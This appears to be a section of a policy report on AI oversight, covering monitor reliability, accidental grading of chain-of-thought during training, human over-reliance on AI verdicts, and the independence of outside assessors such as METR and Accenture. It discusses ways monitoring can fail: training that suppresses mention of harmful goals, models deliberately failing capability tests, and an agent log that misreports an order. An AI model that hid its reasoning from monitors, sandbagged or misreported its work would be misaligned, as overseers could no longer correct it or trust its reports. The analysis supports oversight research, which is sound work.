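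A held-out monitor can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries one training method after another and keeps whichever model gets the fewest flags, it may choose a model whose faults the monitor misses. This pressure is weaker than a direct reward, but it grows with each attempt, so the developer occasionally needs a new monitor or new test cases.

Companies sometimes fail to keep monitoring and training separate. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally let the models that scored its training runs see the written reasoning. This affected 1.5% of the runs graded for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its error after building a system to detect such cases.

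OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees, but notes that a very small effect could add up over a huge amount of training. For example, a model that had only rarely mentioned a harmful goal in its reasoning might have learned not to mention it at all, without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't easily narrow that estimate, because OpenAI treats the amount of training as a commercial secret.

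## What people do with a monitor's report

Even a well-tested monitor depends on people responding sensibly to its reports. This is difficult when faults are rare, because most alerts are then false alarms. People also sometimes misjudge individual reports, either accepting an incorrect one or rejecting a correct one.

### Rare faults and the burden of alerts

Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are faulty. Its monitor catches 95% of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound ones:

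real alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real = 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers have to investigate about 10,100 alerts to find 95 faults. At ten minutes each, that takes about 210 eight-hour days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so the work itself gives reviewers little reason to stay careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

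For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To be confident of that, the company would need to test the monitor on about 300,000 sound sessions with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents shows that very low alert rates are possible, but an alert rate can also be low because the monitor misses faults.

The usual remedy is a second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions. It can be expensive, because it reads about one session in a thousand. Even if it cost 900 times as much per session as the first monitor, the total bill would not quite double. How much reading it saves depends on whether it repeats the first monitor's false alarms:

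| Review before a person sees the alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% | 17 hours |
| Two monitors, with 20% of false alarms repeated | 90 | 2,000 | 4% | 350 hours |

In both versions, the second stage catches an assumed 95% of the faults that reach it, so it discards about five real faults and raises the overall miss rate from 5% to about 10%.

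A second stage is likely to repeat the first stage's false alarms when some legitimate sessions look suspicious. For example, an engineer might have good reason to ask an agent to delete a database, but two models reading the same transcript might both flag the request. The second stage would still save reviewers most of the reading, but 96% of the remaining alerts would be false. A second stage that uses different evidence, such as the engineer's written approval, could clear those cases.

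The five faults that the first monitor missed are lost whatever the second one does. If both monitors tend to miss the same faults, the second will discard fewer of the other 95 than if their misses were unrelated, because those 95 are easier to recognise.

### Second opinions, always shown or on request

A person who receives an alert has two judgements to weigh, the evaluated system's and the monitor's. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments on a simple version of this situation. Participants recruited online judged whether 20 film reviews of nearly 300 words each were positive or negative. They always saw an AI model's verdict, which was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw a second opinion.

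The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of its right verdicts that they reject.

| Participants | Second opinion | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 428 | From another person, always shown | Fell | Rose | No significant change |
| 516 | Labelled as a person's or another AI's, always shown | Fell in three groups of four | Rose in all four groups | Fell in two groups of four |
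| 336 | From another person, on request | No significant change | Rose | No significant change |

The second opinions came from 34 people who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's verdicts. In the experiment with 428 participants, Lu and colleagues drew them from three small groups, who had agreed with the AI on 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. With second opinions from the group that agreed most, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. That looks like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong:

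change in accuracy = 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 percentage points

A change this small could be due to chance. If the two effects stayed the same size, second opinions would raise accuracy only when the AI was right in fewer than about two-thirds of cases, because the more often the AI is right, the more an overseer loses by wrongly doubting it.

The quality of the second opinions explains part of the disappointing result. Lu and colleagues report how often each group agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Those rates imply that the group that agreed least was right on 42% of the reviews, which is worse than tossing a coin. When its members disagreed with the AI, the AI was wrong 26% of the time, barely above its overall error rate of 25%, so their disagreement carried almost no information. When the group that agreed most disagreed with the AI, the AI was wrong 43%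 of the time. Participants relied less on the AI after either group disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong.

In the experiment with 516 participants, people did not respond significantly differently when opinions were labelled as coming from another AI model rather than a person. However, all the opinions were human judgements, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a real second model, which might share more of the first one's mistakes.

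In the experiment with 336 participants, some people had a button that showed them a second opinion, but most of them never clicked it. Only 75 did so at least once: 31 in the group offered high-agreement opinions and 44 in the group offered low-agreement ones. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar participant who had no button. The 31 had an over-reliance rate of 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. The 44 also had lower over-reliance than their matches, but their under-reliance was higher.

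Letting people choose when to get a second opinion therefore helped only when those opinions usually agreed with the AI. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and 31 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate rise in under-reliance. People were also not very good at knowing when to ask. Those 31 requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

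The median participant in the first experiment finished the task in 176 seconds, or about nine seconds per review, so few can have read the reviews in full. The results come from hurried people who used disagreement as a shortcut. A reviewer with thousands of alerts to clear may behave similarly, but a radiologist with one difficult scan may not.

### When advisers agree

Agreement can also do harm by making people less likely to look for a mistake. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system combined an assessment based on images with one based on listed attributes, and gave a single recommendation. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow a correct recommendation (80.0%, compared with 70.8%) but less likely to override a wrong one (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When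 the assessments disagreed, seeing them changed almost nothing, and people overrode wrong recommendations about 46% of the time either way.

Nearly the opposite happened with the film reviews, where disagreement made people more sceptical but agreement did not make them more trusting. This may be because people see a second person as a separate source, but see two assessments inside one system as parts of the same answer. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

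It also doesn't fit well with *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), which presented its AI advisers as separate and still found that agreement led to over-reliance. The 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Each participant made a prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AI models, and then made a final decision. Every model was right on exactly 70% of cases, but the researchers chose models that made different mistakes.

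People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one, but no more accurate with five than with three. When the panel strongly agreed, people followed it too readily. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. An overseer who sees five models agree may not know that, because their errors overlap so much, they are worth only about two independent votes. A display that shows only the majority verdict also leaves out the lone dissent that made these participants more careful.

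### Help with checking facts

A monitor can also give people material they can use to reach their own verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individuals working without it were right on 75.1%.

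The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they gave the sentence to people instead. On these 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences, with about 72 people in each group and another group working alone. The only kind that significantly improved overall accuracy showed people the search results and quoted passages, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. People who saw this were right on 79.3% of the sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, the figures were 64.0%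 and 61.5%, so this help did no detectable harm there.

When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the fact-checker was right, but where it was wrong they did significantly worse than people working alone. Showing people two write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, neither helped nor harmed their performance. When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw only the quotations and took a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

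In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences than they were without it. A company that tested such an aid only on beginners might keep using it after it had become harmful.

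One of these researchers later led a study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), that found much smaller gains on other tasks. It used 1,886 questions about science, facts, long texts and deception, with more than 420 participants. Sending GPT-5-mini's uncertain cases to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of work would have reached only about 78%. The model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer.

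Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. The model alone scored 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts where the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual searches and 25 on long reading passages, but did not raise it on the three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A monitor that splits a transcript into separate steps for review could miss misconduct in the same way.

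### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people know an AI's answer before they check it. In their larger study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot's own answer was right on three of every four questions. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

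People with the chatbot's help were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted its answer every time. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help on questions the chatbot got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the other study, 106 paid freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions. After seeing an answer, they did about 20 minutes of web research and then gave their final view. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. This group judged 73% of the answers correctly, compared with 74% for the others. Among the first people recruited, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the research questions would lead a non-expert to useful information.

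Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more credible. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer got 73% right, and two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main study.

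The chatbot and GPT-4 are old models. The newer ones that overseers now check make fewer mistakes and argue more convincingly, which probably makes confirmation bias harder to avoid.

### Checking what an agent did

An overseer of an agent has to examine a long series of actions as well as a final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program in which an agent operates a web browser. In one session, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a pizza order. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser held only two.

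The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably, although the mistake was in how it had carried out its plan.

A final design showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, overseers who work faster and feel more confident without being more accurate may check less the next time.

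Programmers have the same difficulty with coding agents. In an experiment with 36 participants, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compared correct results, visible failures and silent defects (faults that produce no error message). Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and some had such evidence but misread it.

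### Better judgement or misplaced trust

Some people expect more information to improve an overseer's judgement. Older research on human advisers supports this, since combining independent opinions lets their random errors cancel out. Others expect that an overseer who can't check the AI system can't check the monitor either, so she would blindly trust the monitor instead and feel safer for no good reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn of an "illusion of accountability" when an agent's log gives people something to review but doesn't help them find errors.

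The experiments support the sceptics when a monitor supplies a conclusion. People doubted correct verdicts because of second opinions that were less accurate than a coin toss, overrode fewer mistakes when two assessments agreed, and followed a fact-checker when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI.

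The best contrary evidence is the fact-checker's quotations, which helped people without leading them into its mistakes. The freelancers also had sources to read, yet they became more confident in wrong answers. But they had already seen GPT-4's answer, while the people who read only the quotations never saw the fact-checker's verdict. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison only suggests that people judge evidence better before they know what the AI concluded. An experiment that varied only whether people saw the evidence or the AI's conclusion first would test this directly.

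These studies may also overstate how vigilant overseers would be at work. Participants knew, or soon discovered, that the AI was often wrong. If only one session in 100,000 were faulty, a reviewer would get far fewer reminders to stay alert.

### What an overseer needs

Good evidence is of little use to an overseer who can't understand it or act on it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Gaube and colleagues developed their framework partly to work out what that oversight would have to include. The programmer with the coding agent would need four things:

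- **The right information.** The failed test has to reach her, and soon enough to matter. A warning buried in a log or spread over several programs may never do so.
- **The ability to read it.** She has to notice the warning among many others and know the payment system well enough to see why it matters.
- **Time.** She must be able to investigate before the repair goes live, and her manager must count that as part of her job.
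- **Power to act.** She needs permission to stop the release, the skill to do it safely, and a willingness to accept the cost of a delay.

If any of these is missing, the overseer may be responsible for the outcome but unable to change it. Gaube and colleagues consider this one of the worst results of poor design, because everyone else believes a person is in control. They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other.

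They also have different people handle individual cases and watch for patterns. A radiologist can correct one report, while a safety officer who sees hundreds may notice that the software has become less accurate. Similarly, a reviewer who can only close alerts one by one can't fix a monitor that raises 10,000 false ones, so someone else must track its error rates and have the authority to change it.

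The framework comes from existing research and a seminar of specialists. The paper showed that filling in the framework's template exposes gaps in an oversight plan, but it did not measure whether doing so reduces harm.

### What a useful report contains

The experiments suggest what a monitor should tell the programmer when it questions her agent's work. This invented report contains five parts:

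| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim in question | The agent reports that refunds work for every kind of payment. |
| The evidence and its origin | Two of 14 refund tests failed. The exit codes come from the computer's own log, which the agent can't edit. |
| The monitor's known error rates | In its last trial, the monitor missed 24 of 300 planted faults. About one in three of its alerts on this project has been false. |
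| What the monitor did not check | It ran no tests of bank transfers. |
| A way to look for oneself | A command that repeats the two failed tests, and a link to the lines of code they use. |

Stating the claim gives the programmer something definite to test, so she doesn't judge the agent by how reasonable its approach sounds. Knowing where the evidence came from would have helped the person with the pizza order, who trusted the agent's log even though the basket was on the same screen.

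The error rates have to apply to the programmer's own work. When faults are rare, most alerts can be false even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it is more useful to report how many similar alerts turned out to be real. Such numbers may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. People who saw the fact-checker's confidence scores beside its verdicts still accepted wrong ones, even though the scores were fairly accurate.

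A list of what the monitor did not check matters because people can't easily notice what is missing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users needed to know about sources the agent had not opened and information it had looked for but not found, neither of which appears in a record of its actions. A command that reruns the right test is more useful than advice to check the code, because the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did check but often chose tests that could not reveal the fault.

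Nobody has yet tested a report with all five parts, and their order may matter as much as their content. The monitor could show the evidence first and hide its verdict until the programmer has recorded her own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also decided first and still gave in to panels whose members agreed with each other. Deciding first would also be too slow for thousands of alerts, so a company might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

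A report that finds no fault needs the same parts as one that does. "No problems found" would reassure the programmer much less if she could see that the monitor had run three tests, none of which involved a refund.

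## Outside assessors: access, money and the right to publish

The programmer can test her agent's repair herself, but she can't find out how the developer trained the agent or what the developer's own monitors have caught. The developer holds that evidence and sells the product, so it gains from a favourable assessment. Customers, regulators and the public therefore depend on outside assessors, meaning organisations other than the developer that examine its models or safeguards.

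Developers give outside assessors access partly because they can't publish everything that matters for safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the unpublished material could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to outsiders, who share evidence and conclusions with the public. People then have to trust the assessor instead of the developer, which helps only if the developer doesn't control what the assessor reports.

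### How the terms can bias an honest report

A developer usually decides who examines its AI systems, what the assessors see, how long they have and what they may publish. Each decision can make the published findings more favorable than the facts justify, even if every assessor is honest.

Competent assessors disagree about how much evidence it takes to call something a serious risk. Suppose three of them would report two, five and nine serious problems in the same model. A developer that hires the first gets the mildest report without asking for any changes, and may sincerely believe that assessor has the best methods. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, mentions experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

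Payment can affect an assessor's judgement in close cases. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to wonder whether it will lose business after an unfavourable report. An assessor that needs next year's contract may give the client the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

The choice of question matters as much. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR explicitly excluded the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the intended goals and constraints. Someone who hears only that METR assessed the model could easily assume it checked alignment too.

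Assessors have also had little time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists several cases. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had eight days in April 2026 to test two versions of GPT-5.5. If a team has time for only 30 long runs and sees no misconduct, the true rate could still be about 10%, by the 3/n rule.

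A developer whose approval is required for publication can distort the record further, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose assessors complete ten investigations and find serious problems in three. The developer approves the seven favourable reports and one of the other three. Serious problems then appear in one of eight published reports, or 12.5%, although assessors found them in 30% of their investigations.

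Wording can mislead too. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but the public learned only from METR how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

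An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

### What each level of access can establish

Access has changed a lot since METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* warns readers not to think that METR had "audited" those models. METR did the work under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access that a proper audit would need. No one formally expected its findings to affect decisions to release models.

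Black-box access only lets an assessor send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors should also be able to examine and modify the model itself, and to see how the developer built and tested it. The arrangements of 2026 provide some of this access.

| Access | What an assessor can establish | What can still escape it |
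|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a model can do something harmful | Abilities the model holds back or that need better prompts |
| Reasoning and transcripts | Whether the model noticed a test or knew it was breaking a rule | Motives it never wrote down, and runs the developer didn't supply |
| Internal states and training data | Whether the model holds knowledge it doesn't express, and what its training rewarded | What staff do when a monitor raises an alert |
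| Staff and monitoring systems | Whether safeguards are running, what they have caught and whether the company keeps its promises | Anything the agreement excludes or staff are afraid to mention |

An assessor who can only query a model can prove that a danger exists, but not that it doesn't. One working cyberattack shows that the model can carry out cyberattacks, but a hundred failures might mean that it can't, that the assessor prompted it badly, or that it failed on purpose.

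Reasoning and transcripts help an assessor tell these explanations apart. Astra's reasoning, for example, showed that it had recognised an automated reply. But the assessor needs the raw text, because summaries can be incomplete or missing, as many of Astra's were.

An assessor with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes text) can run its own probes or retrain a copy to bring out abilities that prompts don't reveal. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions. Training records can show whether a developer let its graders see the model's reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did by accident. An outsider who only queried the model would be unlikely to discover this.

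Access to staff lets an assessor compare what a company publishes with what its employees believe. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. If the internal critics had raised a doubt that the public version omitted, METR could have seen it.

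A higher level of access doesn't always include everything in the lower ones. An assessor who works in the developer's offices can still lack information that outside researchers get with an open model. METR's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, for example, excludes the model's architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Architecture can affect how much reasoning a model writes down, so METR might have to rely on Anthropic's explanation of why a model had become harder to monitor. The exclusion of privileged material could matter after an incident, when lawyers are likely to handle some of the most revealing documents.

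How long the access lasts also affects what an assessor can conclude. A 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. By the proposal's standards, even the best current assessments lack features that are routine in older industries.

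### Anthropic's paid and unpaid evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner in this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's part directly.

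Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Faculty published something that frightened Claude's customers, its colleagues elsewhere in Accenture could lose work. Having Faculty assess a rival developer instead wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

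On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

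Accenture's consulting work conflicts with the second condition. Anthropic's payments don't necessarily conflict with the third, which permits a fixed fee. But the developer can still decide whether to renew the contract, so an evaluator could meet the third condition and still have a financial stake in its conclusions.

In October, Anthropic gave METR more access on different terms. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld text.

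These terms took some negotiating. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The right to dispute a redaction is valuable because it lets readers know that something was removed and that METR thought the public should have it, even though they still can't judge whether the missing paragraph mattered.

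METR is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. In the lowest, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under those terms, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

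In September, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, but NDTV reported in October that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, an article on the German technology site appdated, places Faculty in the middle tier. Faculty has the closest business ties to Anthropic of the evaluators, but for now it seems to have less access than METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay.

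METR is more financially independent of AI developers than Accenture is. It accepts no compensation for assessing risks and no money from AI companies or their executives, although developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

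Its critics point to personal ties instead. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the same standard of independence as accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its dispute over "less than two" is some evidence that it hasn't. But evaluating frontier models is a small field, and anyone skilled enough to do it is likely to have friends at the companies.

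The small number of assessors is a more practical problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would always leave something unread. METR can partly deal with this by stating what it didn't examine, and it has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work openly.

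### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI agreed to embed assessors soon after Amodei's pledge, and later signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
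| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to help with debugging and alignment |
| METR | Carry out separate assessments of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of trained models |

Depending on the task, assessors may see model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will also see behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and records of how the company intervened. This information could help Apollo measure how often those systems raise false alarms, but to estimate how often they miss bad behaviour, it would also need a random sample of unflagged cases.

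Goodfire's role is less independent. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it discovers. If Goodfire helps correct a model during training and later reports on that model, it will be partly judging its own work. That doesn't make the work less useful to OpenAI, but another organisation should probably judge the result.

Stan Ventures reports that under OpenAI's earlier rules, the company paid some assessors in money or subsidised computing, never tied payment to favourable results, and reviewed drafts only to remove confidential or dangerous details. Those rules address the most direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides which details are confidential and whom to invite next time.

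Access to staff depends on whether the staff feel able to talk. In autumn 2026, before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to evaluators.

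OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding assessors and was finalising their contracts. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since an employee could break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something important. It isn't clear from the public statements reported by CNBC what the employees shared or whether they had permission.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious with assessors. An employee who knows that a monitor has been switched off may say nothing if the rules on talking to outsiders are unclear. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. For these interviews to work, employees would also need to know in advance what they may disclose.

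### Public commitments and laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan for independent audits and strong internal controls, within a system of self-regulation. The one-page text encourages each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". US President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

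After meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes one commitment at greater length.

| Date | What the companies undertook |
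|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

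These commitments do little to keep the auditor's interests separate from the company's. The companies hire the auditor, and the published wording, as CNA and Sputnik quote it, sets no test for independence beyond "external". A developer could apparently comply by hiring a business partner, as Anthropic has done with Accenture. The board committee might help if it chose the auditor and received the report before managers could edit it, but under the quoted statement it only reviews compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but no penalty.

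California has gone further by giving the state a role. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The idea of verification organisations comes from Fathom, a policy nonprofit, which proposed in 2025 that the government license private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

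Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue, with no government oversight, could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. The risk of losing a licence gives them a reason not to, but only if the state checks their reports against later events or repeats some of their tests. Otherwise, a developer that can choose among licensed evaluators still has a reason to pick a lenient one, and the licence makes the lenient report look more official.

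Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California bills, though OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has backed the use of verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026.

### Should developers pay for their own scrutiny?

Developers can arrange access much faster than legislators can. Anthropic found its first embedded evaluator within a week of Amodei's pledge, and METR's team was at work about a month later. Waiting for a public inspectorate would have left the models of autumn 2026 without this scrutiny, when agents had already broken into outside companies' systems.

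Developers also have the money, and their cooperation gives assessors knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. An assessor must understand how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's goals. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues that outside assessment should complement internal work, not replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply while outsiders bring specialised expertise and independent methods. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Accenture could probably hire and train far more. The planned investment is also much larger than anything METR has raised.

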